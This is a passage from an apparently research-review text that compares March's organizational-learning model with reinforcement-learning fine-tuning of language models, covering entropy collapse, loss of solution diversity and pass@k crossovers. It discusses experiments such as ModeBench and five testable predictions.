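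Clipping is not the main cause of entropy collapse, however. Xu and colleagues trained a model with only one update per batch, so token probabilities had not changed since sampling and clipping never applied. Entropy still dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon approached zero, much as it did with eight updates per batch.

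## How far the organizational models describe a language model in training

Nobody appears to have applied March's 1991 model to a language model tuned by reinforcement learning. Several researchers have combined the two fields in other ways, by adding learning machines to a simulated organization or by building organizations out of language-model agents. The part-by-part comparison and the five predictions below are therefore inferences from the two literatures, not published results.

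### Machines inside March's organization

The most direct link comes from Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, who added machine-learning agents to March's simulation. The machines take in what people know, learn independently, and keep adding what they learn to the organization's knowledge, as the Computational Model Library's *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning* explains. (That 2023 model extends theirs to include trust between people and machines.)

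When the machines learned well from the start, the organization had less need for people who explore, which in this model means people who adopt the code's beliefs slowly. Letting people adjust the machines mostly helped, but when good machines worked alongside slow-learning people, moderate adjustment was best. In a changing world, the organization still needed slow learners, along with a code that quickly adopted the beliefs of the best-informed people.

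Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, describes a dilemma familiar from March's work. People and machines gain from each other because they approach a problem differently, but they become more alike as they adopt each other's insights. In one case, a reinforcement learning system began advising human traders at a trading firm on how to execute their orders. The traders' choices matched the system's in 5.3% of trades before the advice started and in 34.0% afterwards. The firm's overall trading results improved, although the market may also have changed between the two periods. The advice period lasted only 40 business days, which is too short to show whether the growing similarity did any harm. The system was also a simple learner that kept a table of results, not a language model.

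A second group of papers uses language models as the staff of an organization. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulates firms run by language-model agents through fifty years of technological change. In all 24 eras it analysed for this comparison, the firms scored higher for recognizing the leading technology than for choosing where in the industry to invest, by 1.9 points on average. The paper compares this with human firms that see distant opportunities but invest close to what they already do well. However, the same model ran the firms and judged them.

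*Forage V2* (2026) deals with premature convergence in a team of agents. If the team's records put the number of items to find at about 270, the agent that evaluates the search may accept that figure without checking it. The system therefore makes the evaluator answer a fixed list of questions about its estimate in every round after the first. *Knowledge Activation* raises the possibility of a competency trap in a company's stored procedures. In both papers, the teams learn by keeping records that agents read later, so neither paper shows what happens when training changes the model itself.

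### The comparison, part by part

| March's organization | Language model in training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Weights (the model's parameters), which define the policy | Both are a central store, but the code has one belief per dimension and the policy has a probability for every answer |
| Members | Rollouts | Members keep their beliefs from one period to the next, while the training program normally discards rollouts |
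| Superior members | Rollouts with a positive advantage | Fairly well |
| Socialization rate, p1 | No separate setting | Every rollout comes from the current weights, as if p1 were 1 |
| Code's learning rate, p2 | Step size and number of updates per batch | Fairly well |
| Turnover, p3 | New rollouts at every step | Turnover is complete, but the recruits come from the code |
| Turbulence, p4 | A change of task or reward | March's reality changes a little at a time, while a change of task is usually abrupt |

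Jo describes the code as the hub of a network whose members are linked only to the hub. Rollouts have the same arrangement, with the model's weights as the hub. One rollout is not part of another's input, and it affects later ones only by changing the weights.

The code in March's model also adopts some of its best-informed members' errors, much as the update reinforces useless steps in a rollout that reaches the right answer. But the code ignores members who know less than it does, whereas the update pushes the weights away from what a failed rollout did. March's organization stops learning when everyone agrees, while learning on a prompt stops when all the rollouts earn the same reward, even if they use different methods.

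Turnover is the part of the organizational models that most closely fits a language model in training. March warned that turnover is a much poorer source of exploration when recruits resemble the organizational code. This warning applies to all on-policy training, because every rollout comes from the policy itself. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) warns that this can lead to overconfidence, entropy collapse and a plateau in performance.

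March's organization gets variety from outside hires, but a language model samples rollouts from its own policy, so its supply of variety shrinks as the policy converges, which is when variety is most needed. With 10% turnover, March's organization of 50 hires about five people per period. Their beliefs are random, so each has a one-in-three chance of being right on a point where the code is wrong. The chance that at least one of the five is right is 87%, however settled the code is. If a language model uses the right method 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of five rollouts uses it is about 5%. If training has reduced the method's probability to 0.1%, that chance is 0.5%.

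Rollouts aren't exact copies of the code, though, because a policy can keep producing different answers as long as it gives them some probability. Recruits who held exactly the code's beliefs would add nothing to March's organization. Variety disappears in March's model as the members come to agree with the code, whereas a language model loses it as the policy itself narrows.

### Where the comparison breaks down

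The largest difference is that RLVR has a checker. Members in March's model never test their beliefs, so a lone member who is right can adopt the code's wrong belief. In RLVR, a single correct rollout among fifteen wrong ones always has a positive advantage if the checker is accurate. RLVR therefore shouldn't converge prematurely on a wrong answer the way March's model does. It can still fail to produce any correct rollout, or favour one correct answer over others for no good reason.

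Training without a checker removes this protection. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies self-consistency training, in which the reward depends on how much a model's answers agree with each other. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. If the most common answer earns the reward, training will usually reinforce the wrong answer and suppress the right one. This reward is even less tied to reality than learning in March's model, where the organizational code learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own.

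Agreement among rollouts is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the rollouts all come from the same weights and so tend to share the same errors. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a simulation study of teams of people and AI agents, describes two reviewers whose public records don't show whether they agree because they share errors or because one copied the other. Only the first explanation can apply to rollouts, since they don't copy each other.

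In March's model, reality also has one true value per dimension. Once everyone in an organization is right about everything, no variety remains or is needed, so variety is useful only for reaching that point. When a prompt has many right answers, variety may be valuable in itself. d'Aliberti and colleagues give both kinds of reason for keeping several solutions: users may want a choice, and knowing more than one strategy may help the model solve other problems. A fall in the number of solution modes could therefore be a loss to users even if accuracy never suffers, though by March's standard it would be a loss only if it lowered accuracy later.

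In March's organization, a slow learner can hold an unpopular belief for many periods. A rollout does not persist in this way, so an unusual method survives only through the probability that the model's weights give it. March's main remedy, slow socialization, therefore has no direct counterpart in training unless developers store old rollouts or keep separate models.

Finally, March's dimensions change independently, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose it uses a common method 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time on all problems, with these success rates:

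| | Common method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95% | 70% |
| Hard problems | 0% | 10% |

Training on hard problems alone would favour the rare method, because no other method solves them. But if the model chooses a method using the same two logits for every problem, an easy problem pushes it toward the common method two and a half times as strongly as a hard one pushes it toward the rare method. The rare method then gains only if more than 71% of the training problems are hard. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers that threshold to about 54%. With an even mix, the model gets better at easy problems by dropping the rare method, which is the only one that works on hard problems.

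Real models can partly tell easy problems from hard ones, so the conflict should be weaker than in this example. Still, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a result that fits the example. The paper attributes the narrowing of strategies to on-policy sampling, and pass@k improved when training concentrated on problems that the model was unlikely to solve.

### The single learner is a better match

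Levitt and March's practice loop describes the update rule better than the 1991 simulation does. Like the office with two methods, a language model in training tries methods, uses the ones that worked more often, and gets better at the ones it uses. A correct answer contains some tokens that set the method and others that carry it out, and the update makes both more likely. One update therefore produces both kinds of learning that Levitt and March distinguish.

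Suppose a model uses method A for 80% of its answers and gets half of those right. It uses method B for the other 20% and gets only 10% of those right, but with enough practice B would reach 95%, while A would never exceed 70%. Sixteen rollouts contain on average 6.4 right answers by method A and 0.32 by method B, so the model gets twenty times as much successful practice with A. B's success rate is also far below the overall average of 42%, so on balance the updates make the model choose B less often. If B becomes too rare before its success rate passes A's, the model has fallen into a competency trap in the full sense, settling on the inferior method because it had more practice with it.

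Denrell's version of the hot stove effect also fits a language model better than the original. In his version, a learner samples a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it.

The trap could be weaker in a language model than in a firm, for two reasons. Methods often share steps, so practice with A may improve the arithmetic or algebra that B also needs. The base model has also learned from a large amount of text, so it may be competent at B before reinforcement learning begins. A firm's staff may also carry skills from one software system to another, but probably to a lesser extent.

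### Five predictions

If the organizational models do describe a language model in training, experiments should find the following.

1. Early frequency, rather than quality, decides which of several equally rewarded solutions survives. Such solutions can still differ in quality, since one may be clearer or may also work on harder problems. Levitt and March's account and the log-ratio rule both imply this, but the size of the effect depends on the mechanism. If two solutions start at 3:1 and the log-ratio rule dominates, the common one should extend its lead in nearly every run. If sampling noise dominates, the rare one should win about one run in four. The prediction fails if the better solution usually wins from a rare start.

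2. Average success rises while the best of many attempts gets worse. This comes from March's second model, in which knowledge improves the average result but can lower the chance of an exceptional one. For example, a base model that solves each of 100 problems 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@32 of over 99%. If training raises 70 of the problems to 90% and lowers the rest to zero, pass@1 rises to 63% and pass@32 falls to 70%. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a rival view, in which early training may narrow what a model can solve but prolonged training widens it. If so, the prediction holds only for short runs.

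3. Faster learning leads to a lower final level. Every rollout comes from the current weights, which amounts to the fastest possible socialization, and under fast socialization March's organizations ended with more knowledge when the code learned slowly. A fair test compares runs after they have stopped improving, because a slow run will naturally be behind at first. It also has to exclude runs that fail because large steps make training unstable, which has nothing to do with exploration. Cui and colleagues found that performance R follows entropy H according to R = −a × e^H + b, so it reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. If a and b are the same at every learning rate, fast and slow runs have the same ceiling and the prediction is wrong.

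4. An inflow of less-trained variety raises the final level. The equivalent of hiring March's recruits would be to mix in rollouts from the base model or an early copy of the policy. Rollouts from a stronger model wouldn't test the prediction, since they would bring better answers as well as more variety. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points from a method that keeps any one reasoning strategy from dominating training. This supports the broader idea that variety helps, but preserving a model's existing strategies is more like slow socialization than like hiring.

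5. A converged model adapts poorly when the task changes. March's organization without turnover eventually stopped responding to change at all, but a language model with a checker should respond late rather than never. Suppose a new task rewards an answer that a converged model gives 0.1% of the time and a less-trained one gives 10% of the time. That answer appears in about 1.6% of groups of sixteen rollouts from the converged model, and in 81% of groups from the other.

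Wang's simulations show a similar delay in organizations that choose among ways of working. Keeping all past evidence raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 in a stable environment, but slowed adaptation after the ranking of the options reversed. An organization can delete old records after such a reversal, whereas a developer can't easily delete one habit from a model's weights. But the developer can go back to a copy saved before the model converged, which no firm can do.

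## Training experiments: entropy and the number of distinct solutions

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems without trying to keep their entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 93%.

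### The entropy ceiling

In every run, one simple curve linked the two quantities:

R = −a × e^H + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. If a is 10 and b is 50, with accuracy in percent, the model scores 31.8% at an entropy of 0.6, 38.9% at 0.1, and 40% at zero. The ceiling is b − a, the accuracy at zero entropy. A model with no entropy gives the same answer every time, so there are no alternative answers for training to reinforce.

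Cui and colleagues also used the curve to forecast later training steps. For Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the constants to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve.

A good fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the ceiling. In these runs, entropy falls and accuracy rises, both quickly at first, and then both level off. A smooth curve with two free constants would probably fit even if entropy and accuracy each depended only on how long training had run. A better test is to change the entropy and see whether accuracy moves along the curve.

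In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In one run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below 0.37, its value before training. In two others, they updated the model on only some tokens, using those with positive advantages in one run and those with negative advantages in the other.

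| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 45.4% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% |

(Accuracy is for each run's best checkpoint, chosen on one of the five tests. The untrained model scored 20.4%.)

The run that kept entropy up finished with 17 times the entropy of the ordinary run and about the same accuracy. If a single curve related entropy to accuracy across all four runs, it should have scored lower. The first and last runs differ in entropy by a factor of 60 and in accuracy by less than half a point.

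Cui and colleagues state their formula only for runs without entropy control, and they note that researchers who used other models, or data from other policies, saw different patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. The table shows that accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy, which supports them. But preserving entropy improved this model's result by only 0.4 points, so lost entropy can't have been the main limit on the ordinary run. Larger models may have more to gain, since Cui and colleagues' entropy controls added about 2 points to a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 to one with 32 billion.

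### Counting solutions with ModeBench

The finding that tuning narrows a model's output is older than RLVR. As part of the evidence, d'Aliberti and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues on RLHF. But RLHF is poorly suited to studying the loss of equally good answers because its rewards vary by degree, so the outputs that remain may score higher than the ones that were lost.

ModeBench, a set of problems that d'Aliberti and colleagues built at Princeton, rules out this explanation. Every correct solution earns the same reward, and the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is. The set has five kinds of task.

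| Task | What the model must produce | When two solutions count as different | Known solutions per problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points | Any point has a different colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target | The calculation differs in more than the order of a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line program that returns a factor of each of four numbers | It returns a different factor for at least one number | 229 |
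| MathIR | A list of steps that solves an equation | The intermediate equations differ | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients differs | 18 |

Programs that return the same factors count as one solution, even if they look different. If one program returns 2 as a factor of 82 and another returns 41, they count as different solutions. The model gives only its final answer, so the results concern short answers, not chains of reasoning.

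The Princeton group measures variety with pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers are different solutions. Suppose a model answers a colouring problem eight times and gets six right, four with one colouring and two with another. The six correct answers form 15 pairs. Six of those pairs repeat the first colouring and one repeats the second. The other eight pairs differ, so PCMD is 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53. After training, the model gets all eight right, seven with the first colouring and one with the second. Now seven of the 28 pairs differ, so PCMD falls to 0.25, even though accuracy has risen and the model still finds both colourings.

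d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task with GRPO, with Dr. GRPO, and with MaxRL, a method that gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. Each run went through 384 training problems eight times, with 16 rollouts per problem, and they repeated every combination five times. On 128 separate test problems, average PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

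PCMD can fall further in smaller models. Averaged over the tasks, it fell by about 99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 51% to 65% in models with one and three billion.

PCMD fell in all 30 of the Dr. GRPO runs that the researchers checked using only problems a model could solve both before and after training. For this check, they drew 64 new answers per problem on two of the tasks. They restricted the comparison because PCMD needs two correct answers, so the averages before and after training may otherwise cover different problems. A trained model also solves harder problems, which might have fewer solutions that it can find. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, didn't bring the lost solutions back. At the highest temperature they tried, the smallest model's PCMD stayed at or below about 0.02 wherever they could measure it.

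### When a poor solution wins

The Python runs of the smallest model come close to a competency trap. Before training, the model's eight answers to a problem were almost always all worded differently. Later, in all five runs, the model gave the same text every time it answered a problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups contained both right and wrong answers, so nearly all the others produced no update.

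Two of these runs, with identical settings apart from the random seed, ended up solving 17.2% and 100% of the test problems. When the researchers repeated both, each ended at 17.2%. Another 16 runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and entropy bonuses all finished between 17.2% and 17.4%. These similar scores suggest that the model kept settling on much the same simple program, which solves about a sixth of the problems, even though it was capable of finding a solution to all of them. An inferior method became dominant, apparently by chance, and the lack of variety then kept it dominant. The runs don't show whether the model got better at this method with practice, as a true competency trap requires.

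d'Aliberti and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the prediction that early frequency, not quality, decides which solution survives. They had some models practise all their stored solutions equally often, and others practise each one in proportion to how often they had produced it. In the smallest model, practice in proportion to frequency left about 0.32 fewer extra solutions per problem than equal practice, with no detectable difference in accuracy. So giving common solutions more practice reduces variety, as the log-ratio rule implies. The comparison can't show whether a better solution could win if it started out rare, because all the stored solutions earn the same reward.

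### Errors, rewordings and lost strategies

ModeBench has no direct counterpart in ordinary mathematics, where a checker tests only the final number. A fall in entropy there may mean that the model makes fewer errors, words the same argument in fewer ways, or has lost an alternative argument. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes these three cases.

Average token entropy is a weighted mean of the entropy in right answers and the entropy in wrong ones. If wrong answers have more entropy, the average falls as a model gets more answers right, even if neither kind of answer becomes less varied. For example, if entropy is 0.2 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.24, a drop of 29%. Real models behave this way to some extent. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six variants of RLVR, and in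 all 12 cases wrong answers had more entropy than right answers to the same questions, though in two cases the difference could be due to chance.

A harmless loss of wordings can lower entropy more than the loss of a strategy. If a model uses two strategies equally often and words each in four equally likely ways, the entropy over its eight possible answers is ln 8, or 2.08. If it drops three of the four wordings but keeps both strategies, entropy falls to 0.69. If it instead drops one strategy and keeps all four wordings of the other, entropy falls only to 1.39. Jin and colleagues found that token entropy correlates with the share of unique word sequences in a model's answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but rewordings of the same solution also count as unique sequences.

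To measure the loss of real alternatives, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by core strategy, using an automated classification that people had audited. They then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is two when a model uses two strategies equally often and closer to one when it favours one of them. Every trained model they could measure had a lower effective number than the base model, but the loss was modest. The 3-billion-parameter models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of the base model's number, and the 7-billion-parameter models kept 85.9% to 96.2%.

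These losses are much smaller than those on ModeBench, perhaps partly because the model saw each problem fewer times. Yu and colleagues trained on 8,000 problems once each, while the Princeton group trained on 384 problems eight times each. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on about 17,000 problems ended with an entropy of 0.12, while models trained on 616 ended below 0.03. Yu and colleagues also updated only a small set of added parameters, which may limit how much training can change the model. A third possible reason is that a strategy for a mathematics problem is a coarser category than a colouring.

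Entropy was a poor guide to which models had lost strategies. Two of the 3-billion-parameter models finished with very low entropy. One, trained with GTPO, kept 83.7% of its strategies, the lowest share of any model. The other, trained with one of Cui and colleagues' entropy controls, kept 96.0% and had the best average accuracy at that size. Each method was run only once, so differences of a few points could be noise, but a model can evidently have near-zero entropy and still keep most of its strategies.

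Training can also leave a model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that after training, their model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two shrank. The effect was stronger in runs that lost more entropy. This overconfidence resembles the confidence trap that Zollo described in banks.

### Tests of the covariance rule

Under the covariance rule, an update changes tokens' logits according to their advantages, and entropy falls if the likelier tokens' logits tend to rise the most. Cui and colleagues checked the rule on a 7-billion-parameter model by plotting the covariance beside the fall in entropy. Both curves started high and then declined in a similar way. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which would explain why entropy kept falling, and it was larger on easy problems.

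Two later tests seem to contradict each other. Yu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of their models and calculated the covariance from the actual change in the logits. The covariance gave the correct direction of the change in entropy in 42 of 44 comparisons, and the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.97. Jin and colleagues calculated the covariance from the advantages in five training settings and found that it generally correlated weakly with the change in entropy from step to step.

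Both results can be right, because they test different things. Once the movement of the logits is known, the change in entropy follows from calculus, provided the steps are small enough for the approximation to hold. Yu and colleagues' result shows that they usually are. Jin and colleagues' test also depends on the advantages predicting how the logits move. They suspect that this prediction fails because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers use AdamW. Other possible explanations are that training on one problem also moves the logits for others, and that entropy varies from batch to batch for reasons unrelated to the update. Yu and colleagues avoided much of that noise by using the same 200 problems at widely spaced checkpoints.

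The log-ratio rule also relies on the doubtful assumption that logits move in proportion to probability times advantage. If advantages predict this movement only weakly, the rule may give the right direction but not reliable rates. Some evidence supports the direction. Of the runs that Jin and colleagues compared, the one using only positive advantages ended with the least entropy, and the one using only negative advantages ended with the most.

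### Neglected skills

The choice of training problems can produce the same loop. Rollouts are limited, and many training programs favour tasks that currently produce large updates. When the model nearly always fails at a task, it produces groups of wrong answers, which lead to no update. The task therefore looks useless, so the model practises it less and stays weak at it. *FEAST* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and tests one part of it.

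They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three text games: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to targets; the code-breaking game Mastermind; and Countdown. One schedule divided practice equally among the games, while each of the others gave one game about a thirteenth of the total. They ran the unequal schedules over four times as long, until that game had received exactly as much practice as under the equal schedule, on the same problems in the same order.

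The model scored lower on a game when that game was neglected, even after the same amount of practice. After 256 groups of rollouts, the gap was 9.8 percentage points in Sokoban, 18.4 in Mastermind and 2.0 in Countdown. After 512 groups, the model scored zero on the neglected game in all three cases, while under equal shares it had improved on every game.

So a neglected skill can get worse while the model practises something else. The office's new method was easier to rescue because its potential stayed the same while nobody used it. However, Zhu and colleagues fixed the shares in advance, so this experiment shows the harm done by neglect but not how a program comes to neglect a task. The scores of zero could also reflect a general breakdown during the longer training. The evidence on the loop as a whole is that their own sampler, which keeps giving weak groups of problems some practice,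 did better on average and preserved more progress on weak skills than samplers that adapt to current results.

A model has difficulty recovering once its score falls to zero. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' MathIR runs, the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved within eight tries first rose from 22.7% to 36.5%. By update 960 it solved none, and it solved none at any later check up to update 3,072. In a matched run where the model also rehearsed stored correct answers, it reached 74.4%, but nearly all its correct answers to a given problem used the same solution.

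Yu and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model trained with one of the entropy controls. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown so long that they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result for the checker to read. Most updates around that time carried no information about which answers were better, so further training could do little to restore accuracy.

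### Faster and slower learning

Researchers can vary the step size or the number of updates per batch of rollouts to test the prediction that faster learning leads to a lower final level. Jin and colleagues varied only the number of updates.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Problems solved in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
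| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Faster learning reduced entropy and lowered coverage, the share of problems the model could solve at all, by about three points, but average accuracy rose slightly. The prediction therefore holds here for coverage but not for accuracy. Scores on the training problems rose much more with the number of updates than test scores did, so part of the lost coverage may be ordinary overfitting.

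Learning rate had a larger effect on ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried eight settings for the smallest model on each task, with two runs per setting, and picked the one that solved the most problems within eight tries. In two of the five tasks, the best setting used a quarter of the usual learning rate. This raised the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 42.9% in graph colouring and from 53.1% to 60.0% in PantryPlan. It preserved only slightly more variety, and PCMD in PantryPlan still fell from 0.91 before training to about 0.08.

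These results favour the prediction, but two runs is a small sample, and the best of eight settings will tend to look better than it is. All the runs also had the same number of updates, so the slow ones had moved less from the base model. Since training doesn't always increase the share of problems a model solves within eight tries, a slower run can score higher because it has changed less.

### Adapting to a changed task

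The fifth prediction was that a converged model adapts poorly when the task changes. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested a weaker version by changing the task without further training. They took a model's correct answers to a problem, removed one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked.

The experiment compared models trained with Dr. GRPO alone with models that also rehearsed each known solution equally, using four correct answers from each so that accuracy wouldn't affect the result. When a familiar answer stopped working, the more varied models had a working alternative more often, by 19.7 percentage points in graph colouring, 9.8 in PantryPlan and 9.6 in Countdown. The difference was only 0.1 points in MathIR, where neither kind of model had kept much variety. The models had no chance to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether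 a converged model would take longer to relearn.

Narrowing does not always harm performance on a different kind of task. Jin and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics and then tested it on programming. Lower entropy was associated with better programming performance, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The model scored 3.6% on programming before training, 7.9% after training with one update per batch, and 12.4% with four. Training with four updates produced faster learning, lower entropy and lower coverage in mathematics, but more of the model's skill carried over to programming.

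Zhu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the prediction because their model kept learning. After long training on other games, it improved less from the same amount of training on the neglected one. However, its training was split among three games throughout. A direct test would train an early and a late copy of one model on a new task and compare how many rollouts each needs to reach the same score.

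## Models before and after tuning: one attempt against many

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them on 95% of attempts and never solves the other four. The table gives pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
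| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

The tuned model's score can't exceed 60%, because it can't solve four of the problems. The base model's score after k attempts, 1 − 0.9^k, keeps rising and is higher from the ninth attempt on. Researchers call this reversal a crossover. Under Prediction 2, crossovers should be common.

March's competition for first place has a similar reversal: a better average wins against one rival but loses against a hundred. But more variable results help March's organization come first, whereas success rates that vary more from problem to problem lower pass@k for a given pass@1. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%. Pass@k also involves no rivals, since a correct attempt succeeds however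 good the others are.

### The first evidence

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base and tuned models on mathematics, programming, and mathematics problems that include pictures. In every family of models they tested, the tuned models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts.

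The training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, and compared each model's accuracy at one attempt with the base model's pass@256. All six fell short by 42.6 to 43.9 points. As training went on, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

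To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the tuned model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that the base model solved most of these problems through sound reasoning rather than luck.

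Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, without adding new reasoning. As further evidence, they show that the base model was quite likely to write the same solutions as the tuned model to two competition problems. Two problems are too few to show that the conclusion holds in general.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on worked solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, probably because distillation can supply methods that the base model would never have sampled.

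### Gains hidden behind losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. If it becomes able to solve ten new problems but can no longer solve fifteen others, the total falls by five. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore counted gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, going through them 20 times with eight rollouts per problem. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. Meanwhile, the number of lost problems kept growing and came to exceed the number gained.

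Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If one rollout in eight is right, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 12.5%, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but has no room to raise pass@256. It does, however, keep concentrating the policy, which can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. (One success in eight is a rough guide. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will occasionally produce one too, and its pass@256 is 92%.)

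They tested this explanation by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would get no training signal from such a group, but their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifts probability to all other answers, including any rare correct ones. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Training only on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the decline tended to grow with the success rate.

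This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can widen coverage, at least in one training run. It doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems that had been impossible for it. Eight failures in a row are common even on problems the model can already solve occasionally. If a problem has a pass@256 of 99%, all eight rollouts will still fail 87% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from making rare successes more frequent.

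In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, using no solutions written by people. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off rather than falling, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. They write that such training can't go beyond what the model learned from its original text, so by "discovery" they mean bringing out dormant abilities. They also raised the limit on response length in steps during training, from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the early rise in pass@1024 may reflect longer reasoning.

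The gains came early in both Chen and colleagues' counts and the trillion-parameter run. Neither result fits the opposite order that *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes, in which narrowing comes first and widening later.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest improvement. In each of three training rounds, they sample 256 answers per problem to find problems the current model rarely or never solves. They train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests had only 30 problems each, so a few problems can change these averages substantially. The method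 is also partly distillation because it uses a teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning alone.

### Which crossovers are statistically real

Most of these studies draw conclusions from curves that cross on a graph. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

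pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 256, pass@32 is 33%.

The estimates for 30 and 31 attempts use the same stored answers, so if one is too low by chance, the other almost certainly is too. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) instead draws a single band around the curve of differences between the tuned and base models, with a 95% chance of containing the entire true curve. Yang accepts a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

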